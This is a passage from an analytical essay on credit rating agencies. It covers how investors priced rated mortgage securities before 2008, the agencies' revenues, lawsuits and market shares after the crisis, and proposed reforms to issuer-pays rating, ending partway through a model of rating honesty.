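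Adelino's explanation is that checking a deal's loans costs about the same for any tranche but is worth much less to the buyer of a safe one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking costs $50,000 and lets a BBB buyer avoid an expected loss of 1% and an AAA buyer a loss of 0.05%. On a $10m purchase, that saves the BBB buyer $100,000 and the AAA buyer $5,000. The AAA buyer would need to invest more than $100m before checking paid for itself, which may be why AAA yields were informative in the largest deals.

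AAA buyers also had few warning signs. He, Qian and Strahan (2016), in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?*, report that 93% of AAA mortgage securities had two or three AAA ratings and that these ratings agreed 97% of the time. Below AAA, they found that yields predicted losses only for tranches with a single rating, which suggests that buyers looked more closely when an issuer might have hidden a worse rating. This result is narrower than Adelino's, since most of his securities had more than one rating.

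Different institutions tended to buy different tranches. By one newspaper's account, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought as much as $424bn of subprime securities in 2004–2006, and 99% of Fannie Mae's subprime securities were rated AAA. Specialist mortgage funds and CDOs bought much of the rest. These specialists may have been better at ranking bonds, but they charged far too little for the losses that followed.

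### Paying for the grade itself

Buyers could use other information and still give ratings too much weight. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011), in *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, found that ratings were closely related to the prices of subprime bonds even after controlling for many features of the bonds and their loans. But the part of the ratings that those features couldn't explain was much less useful for predicting defaults, so prices seemed to respond to ratings more than the information in them justified. The researchers called this evidence preliminary.

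An earlier Federal Reserve study, Ammer and Clinton's *Good News Is No News?*, found similar evidence in more than 1,300 rating changes on American asset-backed securities. Prices tended to fall when an agency downgraded a security, by more than earlier research had found for corporate bonds, and investors had anticipated less of the bad news.

These results could mean that investors trusted the ratings, but also that they needed highly rated securities. From 2002, American banks had to hold only a fifth as much capital against an AAA or AA mortgage security as against an ordinary business loan. In July 2004, regulators exempted banks from a rule that would have put many off-balance-sheet vehicles back on their books. These vehicles, known as conduits, bought long-term securities with short-term borrowing, and the capital requirement for assets held this way fell to zero. The market for conduits'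 short-term debt grew from about $600 billion to $1.2 trillion by the summer of 2007. About 94% of the assets in conduits that American banks sponsored to hold assets this way were rated AAA.

If banks paid more for highly rated bonds because those bonds required less capital, prices would follow ratings more closely than defaults do, even if the ratings misled no one. Adelino cites work by Kisgen and Strahan showing that rules based on ratings affect companies' borrowing costs. They studied the SEC's decision to give a fourth rating agency official status. The life insurers that bought privately rated bonds are a later example of investors using ratings to save capital.

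### The premium on large issuers' AAA bonds

During the boom, AAA buyers demanded about 15 basis points more from large issuers, as He and colleagues found, which is surprising if those buyers didn't distinguish good deals from bad ones.

The two findings are compatible if AAA buyers relied on a crude rule. Without reading any loan files, a buyer could see that an issuer was large, suspect that agencies went easy on it, and demand a slightly higher yield on all of its bonds. The buyer still would not know which of the issuer's deals were worst. A premium of 15 basis points is also easy to miss in Adelino's test, because yields varied for many other reasons. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles in his full sample was about 95 basis points.

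The studies also measured different outcomes. Adelino used downgrades up to September 2008, while He and colleagues used prices in April 2009, after the market had worsened sharply over the winter. But the larger price fall that He and colleagues found for large issuers' AAA bonds didn't hold up in every version of their test. The evidence that AAA buyers were suspicious of large issuers is therefore stronger than the evidence that their suspicion identified the bad bonds.

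### Fund managers who had never seen a crisis

Chernenko, Hanson and Sunderam (2015), in *Who Neglects Risk?*, traced what 987 American mutual funds held between 2003 and 2010. In 2003 experienced and inexperienced managers each had about 3% of their portfolios in CDOs and securities backed by subprime or Alt-A mortgages. By 2007 experienced managers held about 4.5% and inexperienced managers 8.5%. About three-quarters of the difference was in AAA securities.

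Managers' past experience also affected how much they bought. In 1998 Russia defaulted, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and the prices of risky bonds fell sharply. Managers who had worked through that year held less of the new securities in 2007, and those who had lost money then held even less. Only 31% of the managers active in 2007 had been running funds in 1998. Inexperienced managers also bought more if they lived where house prices had risen fast.

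The bonds that inexperienced managers held paid higher yields, but only because they were newer or had lower ratings. Among bonds with the same rating and year of issue, yields did not differ. The inexperienced managers seem to have been more optimistic about the whole class of securities, rather than seeking out bonds that other buyers distrusted.

Poor incentives don't easily explain this pattern. Investors rewarded experienced and inexperienced managers with about as much new money for good performance, so both groups had similar reasons to gamble. Chernenko and colleagues can't tell whether the experienced managers expected more losses or just disliked risk more. Mutual funds were also a small part of the market. At the end of 2007, the funds in the study held $52bn of the roughly $2.4 trillion in these securities.

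### Buyers who may have wanted inflated ratings

Calomiris argues that professional investors knew the ratings were inflated and preferred them inflated. An inflated grade helped them satisfy investment and capital rules, and it made fund managers look good, because they could show clients an AAA portfolio that earned the yield of an AA one. As Ashcraft and Schuermann note, investment mandates often didn't distinguish between structured and corporate ratings, which made this easier.

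On this view, a manager paid according to the size of the fund had little reason to tell clients that good investments had run out and to return their money. If the bonds failed, everyone could say that the agencies had approved them, which Calomiris calls "plausible deniability".

Before CDO sales peaked, any professional buyer could have learned from Moody's own published figures that CDO tranches were riskier than company bonds with the same rating. As of December 2005, CDO tranches rated Baa had a 20% chance of defaulting within five years, compared with 2% for company bonds rated Baa.

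But buyers may have thought the figures irrelevant to them, since many of the early CDOs that failed held junk bonds, while the newer ones held mortgages. Chernenko and colleagues also cite research showing that people who worked in securitization bought bigger houses during the boom, which they would have been unlikely to do if they expected a crash. Calomiris is probably right about some buyers, especially those with capital rules to satisfy, but the evidence on fund managers and house purchases suggests a good deal of sincere optimism.

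### What 15 basis points would cover

A buyer who suspected that the ratings were inflated and demanded 15 basis points more would have received an extra $150,000 a year on a $100m holding, or $750,000 over five years. The table compares this with the average losses that Ospina and Uhlig reported for bonds from 2006–2008. The last column shows how likely a slump severe enough to cause those losses would have to be over the five years for the expected loss to equal the extra interest.

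| Bond | Loss on $100m | Extra interest over five years | Break-even chance of the slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime AAA | $0.7m | $0.75m | covered even if certain |
| Alt-A AAA | $9.5m | $0.75m | 8% |
| AA | $56m | $0.75m | 1.3% |

For the Alt-A bonds, the premium covered less than a twelfth of the loss, which was enough only if the chance of a national housing slump was below about 8%. In 2006 an 8% chance might have seemed reasonable, or even high, so the size of the premium doesn't prove that AAA buyers were careless. For AA bonds, the premium was adequate only if such a slump was very unlikely.

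Strictly, one should compare the extra yield on large issuers' bonds with their extra losses, because buyers were also paid for ordinary risk. Large issuers' AAA bonds fell about 10 points further in price, so this comparison gives nearly the same answer as the Alt-A row. Investors should also demand a yield that more than covers the expected loss on a bond that fails only when everything else does. Coval, Jurek and Stafford, whom Adelino cites, argue that buyers of senior structured bonds neglected this and paid too much.

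### Why the discount didn't discipline the agencies

When investors discount a rating, the issuer has to offer a higher yield, but the agency still collects its whole fee. On a $1bn deal, an extra 15 basis points would have cost the issuer $1.5m a year, and S&P would still have earned up to $1.2m for the rating.

A discount can hurt the agency indirectly, if issuers find that its ratings no longer get them a good price for their bonds. As an invented example, suppose a strict agency would rate 80% of a $1 billion deal AAA and a lenient one 85%. AAA bonds pay 0.25 percentage points over the benchmark, and the rest pay 1 point over it on average. Hiring the lenient agency turns $50 million of lower-rated bonds into AAA and saves the issuer $375,000 a year. But if buyers demanded 0.05 percentage points more on all the AAA bonds because the lenient agency had rated them, the issuer would pay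 an extra $425,000 a year and would do better to hire the strict agency.

The premium that He and colleagues measured depended on the issuer's size, not on the rating agency. A large issuer that switched to a stricter agency couldn't count on buyers to drop the premium, so it had little reason to switch. A premium of 15 basis points could have been ample discipline if it had depended on the agency.

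Buyers of commercial mortgage deals sold between 1993 and April 2007 seem to have done little to penalize the absence of a strict agency. Calomiris considers Moody's stricter than S&P and Fitch, partly because it rated expected loss. In deals where Moody's and Fitch both rated the AAA tranche, 24.8% of the lower tranches had a rating from Fitch but not Moody's, and only 7.1% had one from Moody's but not Fitch. In deals where Moody's and S&P both rated the AAA tranche, the corresponding figures were 19.2% and 9.9%. Having Moody's rate the lower tranches too would have cost little, so issuers probably left it out because its ratings would have been lower.

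Calomiris concludes that buyers welcomed inflated ratings, since they could have made the inflation unprofitable by paying less for securities Moody's hadn't rated. The figures would be the same if buyers hadn't noticed, though, and either way Moody's lost the work because it was strict.

A rating agency executive told Calomiris that his firm had lost a deal because it wouldn't approve as much AAA debt as its rivals. The agency warned a prominent investor not to buy, and the investor replied, "we have to put our money to work." The executive had an interest in blaming buyers, but his story shows that a strict agency needed enough investors to refuse to buy a deal without its rating. The agency would not have won its fee back if investors had only demanded a slightly higher yield.

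## What the rating agencies lost after 2008

In Lo's model, a single default on a highly rated deal destroys an agency's reputation, and with it all its future income. By the end of 2008, Moody's, S&P and Fitch each had thousands of failed ratings. If their business depended on investors' trust, as they had always said, they should have lost most of that business, including the parts unrelated to mortgages.

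### Moody's income with and without structured finance

Moody's is the easiest of the three to check, because S&P and Fitch belong to larger groups. It reported roughly these figures:

| Year | Total revenue | Structured-finance ratings | All other ratings | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $2.04bn | $0.88bn | $0.75bn | $754m |
| 2007 | $2.26bn | $0.89bn | $0.89bn | $701m |
| 2008 | $1.76bn | $0.41bn | $0.79bn | $458m |
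| 2009 | $1.80bn | $0.30bn | $0.91bn | $402m |

(The rest of the revenue came from data and software.)

Structured-finance income fell by two-thirds in two years. Income from all other ratings dipped in 2008, when companies could hardly sell bonds, but by 2009 it was slightly higher than before the crisis. This is close to what Hunt expected, but it fits poorly with the model of Mathis and colleagues, in which an agency stays honest because a scandal in one product would also make it lose its income from the others.

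The fall in structured-finance income is weak evidence that the agencies were punished, since new deals had stopped for everyone. Its failure to recover fully is stronger evidence. In 2023 Moody's earned about $400m from structured finance, less than half the 2007 figure even before adjusting for inflation. But the lucrative subprime deals and mortgage CDOs hadn't returned either.

Moody's shareholders expected worse. The share price fell nearly 80%, from about $75 in early 2007 to about $16 in early 2009, while the American stock market as a whole lost a little over half. Investors who sold at the bottom missed a large recovery. Lincoln (2026), in *Pensioenfonds Rail & OV Buys New Position in Moody’s Corporation $MCO*, valued a Dutch pension fund's 16,507 shares at about $7.5m, which implies a price of about $454 in the third quarter of 2026. Jeon and Lovo put the whole company's value at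 about $18bn at the end of 2005, and StockStory, a stock-analysis service, put it at $84bn in October 2025.

Profits have grown too. Moody's made $734m in the third quarter of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Moody's Corp. Bottom Line Rises In Q3* (2026), up from the $646m that AP's *Moody’s* (2025) reported for the same quarter a year earlier. The 2026 quarterly profit was more than Moody's made in all of 2007.

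These comparisons overstate how well the ratings business has done, because Moody's has also built up its data and software arm and bought back many of its own shares. Moody's ratings revenue was $2.9bn in 2023, according to a staff report by the SEC (2025), against $1.78bn in 2007. That is a rise of 63%, but American consumer prices rose by nearly half over the same 16 years, so the business grew by only about a tenth after inflation. Growth then picked up sharply, with revenue in the first half of 2024 up 35% on a year earlier at Moody's and 31% at S&P. The agencies might have grown faster between 2007 and 2023 without the scandal, but these figures show nothing like the collapse in the models.

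### Who rates bonds now

The three agencies' share of the market has hardly changed. They accounted for 98.8% of outstanding ratings in 2007, when agencies began reporting the numbers to the SEC, and 94.15% at the end of 2023. They took 91.9% of the industry's revenue in 2023, down from 94.1% in 2020. In 2013, Jeon and Lovo cited the common estimate that Moody's and S&P each had about 40% of the market and Fitch about 15%, whether measured by revenue or by bonds rated.

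Government bonds dominate these totals. They account for more than three-quarters of all ratings, largely because so many American towns and states sell bonds. The SEC figures for individual categories at the end of 2023 show more variety:

| Outstanding ratings | S&P | Moody's | Fitch | All other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 55.2% | 33.5% | 10.2% | 1.1% |
| Company bonds | 43.5% | 26.1% | 16.8% | 13.7% |
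| Structured finance | 20.2% | 27.5% | 19.5% | 32.8% |

The three large agencies lost the most market share in structured finance, the product they had rated worst. They had 91% of structured-finance ratings in 2012, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody’s and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012), and about 67% at the end of 2023. Part of the drop occurred because DBRS, the largest of the smaller agencies, reclassified many of its ratings from government bonds to structured finance in 2023. The rest could be because investors came to prefer agencies without a record of failure, or equally because issuers found the newcomers easier to please. Market shares alone aren't enough to determine which.

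Most bond issuers still use the same rating agencies. In 2024, S&P rated about 77% by value of the American debt it could have rated, according to S&P Global's *U.S. Debt Market*.

### Ratings as free speech

For decades the agencies had a strong defense against investors who sued over a bad rating. They argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a rating because it is an opinion on a matter of public interest, like a newspaper editorial. Under this argument, which several courts accepted, an investor had to prove that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

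The First Amendment defense was weaker for structured finance, because agencies often rated deals that banks offered only to selected buyers. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and other investors sued Moody's and S&P over their ratings of notes from Cheyne, an investment vehicle that held mortgage securities. In 2009 Judge Shira Scheindlin, in New York, ruled that the First Amendment didn't protect ratings given to a small group of investors in a private sale. The agencies settled the case in 2013.

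Other investors did badly in court. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that agencies that had helped structure a bond weren't liable as underwriters, the firms that sell it to the public. The next year another appeals court rejected a suit by Ohio pension funds because it considered a rating a prediction rather than a statement of fact. An investor who had relied on an AAA rating could therefore lose most of a bond's value and have no case against the agency.

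The US Justice Department sued S&P in February 2013, claiming that it had committed fraud by telling investors its ratings were independent and objective when it was shading them to win business. S&P replied that such statements were "puffery", too vague for anyone to rely on. This was a remarkable argument from a company that had spent years citing its reputation for independence as the reason investors could trust it, although defendants often try any argument that might end a case early. Judge David Carter refused to dismiss the case.

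### What the settlements cost

In February 2015, S&P settled with the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia for $1.375bn. It paid another $125m to CalPERS, the Californian public pension fund. Moody's settled with the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia in January 2017 for about $864m, having already paid CalPERS $130m. Neither agency admitted breaking the law, but both agreed to statements of fact about how they had rated the bonds.

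If structured finance's share of profit equalled its share of revenue, it made Moody's about $600m in 2006 and 2007 together. The government settlement cost Moody's roughly $260m more than that, so it was a serious penalty, at least by this measure.

But Moody's paid the $864m settlement ten years later, in early 2017. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that was worth about $333m in early 2007, a little over half the profit from those two years. The boom had also lasted longer than two years, and structured finance probably had better margins than ordinary ratings. An agency that had foreseen the exact settlement and cared only about money might still have taken the business. At its 2026 rate of profit, Moody's could earn $864m in about three and a half months.

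Shareholders took the legal threat seriously. Shares in S&P's parent company fell by about 14% on the day news of the Justice Department's suit came out. Legal liability might therefore restrain an agency where reputation doesn't, if the penalties are large enough and come soon enough.

### A liability rule that lasted a few hours

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the crisis, Congress tried to make rating agencies easier to sue. American law makes experts such as auditors liable for errors in a prospectus if they agreed to let the issuer quote them in it. The SEC had exempted rating agencies from this rule since the early 1980s, and the Act abolished the exemption.

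The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings in prospectuses. SEC rules required a prospectus for publicly sold asset-backed bonds to disclose any rating on which the sale depended, but issuers needed the agencies' consent to include it. Ford's finance company, which funds car loans by selling such bonds, asked the SEC for help. On July 22, 2010, the day after the President signed the Dodd-Frank Act, SEC staff told Ford that they wouldn't recommend enforcement action against issuers that omitted the ratings. That November, they extended this assurance indefinitely.

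The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings in registration statements, where the agencies could have been held liable for them as experts. They risked little by refusing, because all three did so and issuers had nobody else to turn to. Investors kept using the ratings and read them elsewhere. A legislature that wants this kind of liability would have to attach it to the rating itself, wherever the agency publishes it.

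### Did investors trust the agencies less?

An agency can lose its reputation without losing income, so trust is worth checking separately. Corporate bonds are the most useful place to look, because the agencies had not obviously misrated them.

deHaan (2016), in *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, found that corporate ratings performed no worse during or after the crisis than before it, and by most of his tests they performed better afterwards. Sophisticated users of the ratings nevertheless relied on them less. An earlier version of the work, Dehaan's *The Financial Crisis and Credibility of Corporate Credit Ratings*, reports that people pricing company debt gave less weight to ratings and more to the companies' accounts.

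Investors relied less on ratings even though the ratings had not become less accurate. deHaan thinks the likely explanation is that the mortgage failures damaged the agencies' reputation across the board. Mathis and colleagues seem right on this point and Hunt wrong, because investors did judge one kind of rating by another.

Prices of credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against a company's default, suggest the same thing. *The Credit Rating Crisis and the Informational Content of Corporate Credit Ratings* examines Moody's announcements between September 2004 and December 2009, and finds that swap prices reacted considerably more to them before the crisis. The later, weaker reaction doesn't necessarily mean distrust of the ratings, though. Swap prices moved sharply in 2008 and 2009, so they may already have reflected most of the bad news by the time Moody's announced it.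 Frightened lenders also tend to read a company's accounts more carefully, whoever has rated it.

Investors probably lost some trust in corporate ratings, yet Moody's earned more from ratings outside structured finance in 2009 than in 2007. In the models, an agency's fee falls when its reputation does, but in practice the link was weak. Issuers still needed a rating, and paid the usual fee for it, even when investors only half-believed it.

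### How S&P lost one market and won part of it back

The 2008 crisis is a poor test of reputation because it hit all three agencies at once. An episode in July 2011 involved only S&P. Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were about to complete a $1.5bn sale of bonds backed by commercial mortgages. S&P had given the bonds preliminary ratings, and investors had agreed to buy them. S&P then discovered an inconsistency in how it had been calculating the borrowers' loan payments and withdrew the ratings, so the banks had to cancel the sale.

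Issuers of "conduit" deals, which pool many commercial mortgages from different borrowers, largely stopped hiring S&P. Most of these securities have ratings from several agencies, so Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, compared S&P's grades with those of other agencies. They found that after losing this business, S&P became more lenient relative to its rivals and won back some of the deals over the same period. They conclude that an agency can recover market share after damage to its reputation by giving more optimistic ratings.

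*Reputations and credit ratings*, an earlier summary by Becker, adds that S&P eased its standards most for large deals and important issuers. An agency desperate for business would be most generous in these cases, and the pattern matches what Efing and Hau found about favored clients before the crisis.

The SEC later charged S&P over its conduct in this market, finding that in 2011 it had told investors it was using one method while using a more lenient one. The SEC also found that when S&P introduced new criteria in 2012, it published a misleading article claiming that its AAA bonds could survive a slump like the Great Depression. In January 2015 S&P agreed to pay about $77m to the SEC and two states, and to stay out of conduit ratings for a year.

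S&P never fully recovered. It rated 21.3% by value of new private-sector commercial mortgage deals in the United States in 2022, 38.1% in 2023 and 23.4% in the first half of 2024, ranking fourth or fifth among five agencies each time. KBRA, an agency founded after the crisis, rated over 40% in all three periods.

### Why S&P's response is awkward

S&P in effect loosened its standards after it was caught rating badly, though defenders of reputation as a discipline argue that an agency in that position will tighten them to regain trust.

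The simplified example from the second section shows why an agency might profit from relaxing its standards after a scandal. With a good name worth 20 and a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss was 2, so it wasn't worth relaxing a standard for a gain of 1. If a scandal cuts the value of the name to 5, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and relaxing the standard becomes profitable, much as it does for agencies with very poor reputations in Camanho and colleagues' model.

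In some of the models, an agency can rebuild its reputation by refusing bad deals. But this works only if investors see the refusals, and in structured finance they usually don't, so an agency that nobody hires can't show how strict it is. S&P could have published critical comments on deals it hadn't rated, but that would have been unlikely to bring issuers back.

S&P also had to repair its reputation with both banks and investors. The banks were angry that S&P had wrecked a sale after promising a rating. They could forgive that more easily if the next ratings were generous, whereas investors had reason to want stricter ones. Since the banks chose which agency to hire, S&P had more to gain from pleasing them. Frenkel's model, in which an agency has one reputation with investors and another with issuers, therefore fits this episode better than the models in which only investors matter.

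Ratings shopping could explain part of the result without any change in S&P's standards. If issuers distrusted S&P and hired it only when its preliminary ratings were unusually good, its published ratings would look more generous than its rivals' even if it judged every deal as before. Baghai and Becker's comparison with other agencies' ratings of the same deals doesn't remove this problem, which comes from the selection of deals. S&P's earlier ratings may also have been too strict, because it had tightened its criteria for these mortgages after 2008. Neither possibility lends much support to the agencies' old defense, since in both cases S&P recovered business through higher ratings rather than visible rigor.

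### Why the agencies survived

One explanation is that the agencies' main product, company ratings, kept working after the mortgage ratings failed, as deHaan found, and companies went on buying them. Cornaggia and colleagues' results for Moody's ratings between 1980 and 2010 are compatible with this. According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, structured finance was Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, and structured bonds defaulted unusually often compared with other bonds of the same grade. A company treasurer could reasonably think that the problem was confined to structured finance.

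Accuracy can't fully explain the agencies' survival, because they also made famous mistakes about companies. All three still rated the energy company Enron investment grade a few days before it went bankrupt in 2001, and they rated Lehman Brothers investment grade on the morning of its bankruptcy in 2008, as Jeon and Lovo note.

Jeon and Lovo think the agencies' continued power supports Partnoy's view that they sell regulatory licences. The Dodd-Frank Act provided a partial test by telling federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules. If regulation had been the main source of demand for ratings, the rating agencies' income should have fallen as those references disappeared, but it kept growing. The test is only partial because state insurance regulators and many regulators abroad kept using ratings.

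Private rules may matter as much. Ratings appear in investment guidelines and in contracts that require a borrower to put up more collateral after a downgrade, and Congress didn't change these. Some of these documents name particular agencies. According to an article in the newsletter Open Banker, state pension systems with more than $1 trillion in assets can't buy bonds rated only by smaller agencies. The article was written to promote those agencies, but the barrier it describes is plausible. Replacing one agency's name in thousands of documents is tedious, and no fund gains much by going first.

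Investors who wanted to switch also had few alternatives. The SEC approved seven new agencies between 2003 and 2008, which brought the total to ten by 2010, but most were small or specialized. Even at the end of 2023, the three large agencies employed 4,413 credit analysts, compared with 1,047 at all the others combined. A fund that owns thousands of bonds wants grades it can compare across all of them, and only a large agency can supply those. The exception is insurance, where A.M. Best had a long record and still has more ratings outstanding than S&P, Moody's or Fitch.

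The lack of a rival to Moody's, S&P and Fitch mattered even more because all three had failed together. After the Enron scandal, Arthur Andersen's clients could move to four other large auditors with better reputations. An issuer that left Moody's after 2008 because of its mortgage ratings would have found similar failures at S&P and Fitch.

S&P's experience in 2011 is the best evidence for this explanation. The mistake that led to the cancelled sale was trivial compared with the mortgage failures, and it caused no losses on AAA bonds. But only S&P had made it, so issuers could punish S&P by hiring Moody's, Fitch or one of the newer agencies, and they did so almost at once. Models with a single agency can't capture this, because they leave out how an agency's reputation compares with its competitors'. They therefore overstate the risk an agency takes when it lowers its standards along with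 its rivals. An agency that stays strict while the others loosen their standards gives up fees for an advantage it may never get to use.

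## Reforms to who pays, and the quality of ratings since

Issuers choose the rating agency, so S&P could win back business by pleasing them. Most of the remedies that politicians and economists proposed after the crisis tried to weaken issuers' power over the agencies, but few took full effect. The milder ones changed when issuers pay or what they must disclose, while others would have let someone else choose or pay the agency.

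### Fees that don't depend on the rating

On June 5, 2008, Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, announced an agreement with Moody's, S&P and Fitch about mortgage securities. Banks had been getting free previews from several agencies and then hiring the one with the best rating, according to Mondo Visione's *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements* (2008). The agencies promised to charge for their work whether or not the bank hired them.

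An issuer that must pay for every opinion has less reason to collect several and discard the worst. In the earlier example of a complex $1bn deal, choosing the more lenient of two honest agencies gave the issuer an extra $23m of AAA bonds. If those bonds pay 0.75 percentage points less interest than the ones below them, the issuer saves about $170,000 a year, or $520,000 over three years. For that saving, the issuer would pay $300,000 for a second opinion, but not S&P's top fee of $1.2m. An upfront fee therefore deters the practice only if it is large enough, and the agreement required only partial upfront payment, according to CBS News' *N.Y. attorney general eyes credit ratings agencies*.

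Upfront fees also do little to stop an issuer from taking future business to a more lenient agency. Suppose a bank sells 20 deals a year, each worth $1m to the agency. Even if the agency collects the full $1m for a deal it rates strictly, the bank can take the other 19 elsewhere. Pagano and Volpin (2010) raise this objection in *Credit Ratings Failures and Policy Options*, and add that issuers can find the most lenient agency by comparing the agencies' models. The reform is therefore weakest against large repeat issuers, where the evidence of favoritism is strongest.

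All three agencies welcomed the agreement. It ran for 42 months, imposed no fines and covered only the riskier kinds of mortgage security, according to American Banker's *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement*. The market for those securities had already collapsed, so there was little chance to see whether the new fees worked.

### Revealing the ratings that issuers reject

The agencies also promised Cuomo that they would disclose every deal that banks submitted for an initial review. Investors could then see that a bank had approached, for example, Moody's and dropped it, although they wouldn't learn what grade Moody's had in mind. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, this disclosure is enough to make the issuer publish every rating.

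In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley (2014) treat hidden ratings as the only distortion that always arises when issuers pay. A later draft concludes that issuer payment is efficient if the law can force disclosure. If it cannot, issuers buy too many ratings and investors learn too little from the ones they see.

Disclosure reduces ratings shopping among honest agencies, but it wouldn't have helped much when Moody's and S&P both gave a deal an undeserved AAA. Evidence from Griffin and colleagues suggests that these shared errors were the larger problem with CDOs.

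The SEC also tried to expose lenient ratings through rule 17g-5, which made the data behind a structured deal available to agencies the issuer hadn't hired, so that they could publish their own ratings. The program had produced only one or two ratings by the time the SEC reported on it in December 2012, according to Franken (2013) in *Credit Rating Agencies*, a speech to the Senate. Agencies earned nothing for the extra work, and Troy Paredes, an SEC commissioner, pointed out that criticizing a deal might also make it harder to win business from issuers.

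### Letting someone else choose the agency

Mathis and colleagues proposed that issuers pay a central platform, which would then choose and pay the agency. In 2010 Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker put a similar idea to Congress. Under their amendment, a board of mostly investors, such as managers of pension funds and university endowments, would assign an agency to give each structured product its initial rating. The board would consider the agencies' capacity and expertise at first, and later their accuracy too. The Senate approved the amendment by 64 votes to 35 (PropertyCasualty360, 2010).

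An issuer that can't choose its agency can't shop for a rating or reward leniency with more deals. In the simplified example from the second section, an agency could earn an extra 1 a year by relaxing its standard. If agencies are assigned to deals, that gain disappears, so even a small risk to an agency's reputation is enough to deter it from deliberately inflating ratings.

But having a board assign ratings gives an agency no reason to work hard. If it gets deals anyway, it can save money by hiring fewer analysts. This was the danger in Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model. The board was supposed to prevent this by favoring accurate agencies. In 2006, however, it would have judged them on years of rising house prices, when bad mortgage ratings looked nearly as good as careful ones. The board would also have assigned only the initial rating, so an issuer that wanted a second could presumably still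 have chosen who gave it.

S&P's representative raised a different objection, telling the SEC in 2013 that government assignment could create uncertainty, slow markets and disrupt the flow of capital.

In the final Dodd-Frank Act, Congress replaced the board with an instruction to the SEC to study the idea. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the SEC was to set up an assignment system unless it decided that an alternative would serve the public better. The SEC's study, which Orrick summarizes, compared assignment with a modified 17g-5 program and other ways of paying agencies. The study recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013. Two months later, Franken complained that the SEC still hadn't proposed meaningful reforms.

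*Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel, 2020), a defense of issuer payment, reports that the SEC held several more meetings in 2019 and 2020 on alternative ways to pay agencies. No assignment system followed.

### What would change if investors paid

Pagano and Volpin would prefer to have investors pay for ratings, as they did before the 1970s, and to give them free access to the loan data. They admit that ratings would leak to people who hadn't paid, and that issuers might find indirect ways to pay, such as buying consulting services. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, find that having investors pay is efficient if this free-riding can be overcome, but otherwise produces too little information.

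Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, study a rating agency that may be lazy rather than corrupt. The agency must work to find out whether a project is sound, and nobody else can see how hard it works. The best contract therefore makes its fee depend on both the rating it gives and how the project turns out. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh then compare the outcomes when the rating is ordered by the firm behind the project, by investors, or by a planner acting for everyone.

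In the model, ratings contain more errors when the firm orders them than when investors do, and more in either case than the planner would accept. But investors also order ratings that aren't worth their cost. If one project in 100 fails and a failure loses $1m, even a perfect rating saves only $10,000 per project on average, so paying $15,000 for it is a waste. Depending on how good people expect projects to be, this waste can outweigh the gain in accuracy, so either arrangement can be better overall.

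The model also explains why agencies are slow to correct their mistakes. The best way to make an agency careful the first time is to pay it nothing once that rating proves wrong, but then it has no reason to work on the revision. The best compromise is a low fee for the revision, so the agency puts too little effort into it. Such delays are common with corporate bonds. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite research showing that 75% of the price change associated with a typical downgrade happens before the agency announces it.

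The model leaves out ratings shopping and assumes the firm knows no more about its project than anyone else. Both simplifications probably make the issuer-pays system look better than it is.

Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, find a cost of investor payment that has nothing to do with free-riding. In their main model, a firm's output is the sum of its manager's effort and the firm's underlying quality, and the agency has a signal about each. Investors want to trade on the firm's quality, so an agency that they pay puts all the weight on that signal. The manager may have to sell shares before the results are known and wants effort to show up in the price. An agency that the firm pays therefore combines the two signals, and the manager works harder because effort now improves the rating. (The rating must still say something about quality,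 or the market would ignore it.)

The rating most informative to investors therefore gives the manager the least incentive to work. In a version of the model for debt, issuer-paid ratings similarly make a firm's refinancing terms depend on its managers' actions. Forcing investors to pay would weaken the managers' incentive to work.

This argument applies better to company ratings than to structured-finance ratings. A company's managers can improve its credit after they see the rating, but the loans in a mortgage pool have already been made. The firm collecting the payments can make some difference, and lenders might choose borrowers more carefully if they expected a strict rating, but neither is comparable to a manager who has years to make a company safer.

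### Comparing agencies with different customers

The best natural experiment on who pays took place in the 1970s. From 1971 to June 1974, S&P charged investors while Moody's charged issuers, and Moody's ratings were systematically higher. In the three years after S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings essentially matched Moody's, according to research by Jiang and colleagues that Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite.

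Moody's serves as a comparison because a recession or a change in the bond market should have affected both agencies. But the evidence comes from only one switch by one firm. The closing of the gap shows that S&P became more generous relative to Moody's, but not that its new ratings were less accurate, since it could have been too strict before.

Cornaggia and Cornaggia later compared the accuracy of ratings from Moody's and Rapid Ratings, a small agency funded by investor subscriptions. They found that Moody's took longer to reflect bad news and was more generous, mainly with bonds near the bottom of investment grade. A lower rating would have stopped many regulated investors from buying those bonds, so the bias could come from regulation as well as from issuers' fees. The two agencies also differ in size and method, which makes this comparison weaker evidence about the effect of who pays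 than S&P's switch.

### The case for blaming regulation

Cole and Cooley (2014) call the concern about issuer payment largely a distraction. In their model, an agency charges a fee c for each rating, and an honest rating costs it e to produce. An agency that skips the work and rates at random keeps the whole fee, but investors find out after one period and never use it again. Honest work pays c − e in every period. If β is today's value of one dollar received next period, honesty is worth more when

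(c − e) / (1 − β) > c, which simplifies to βc > e.

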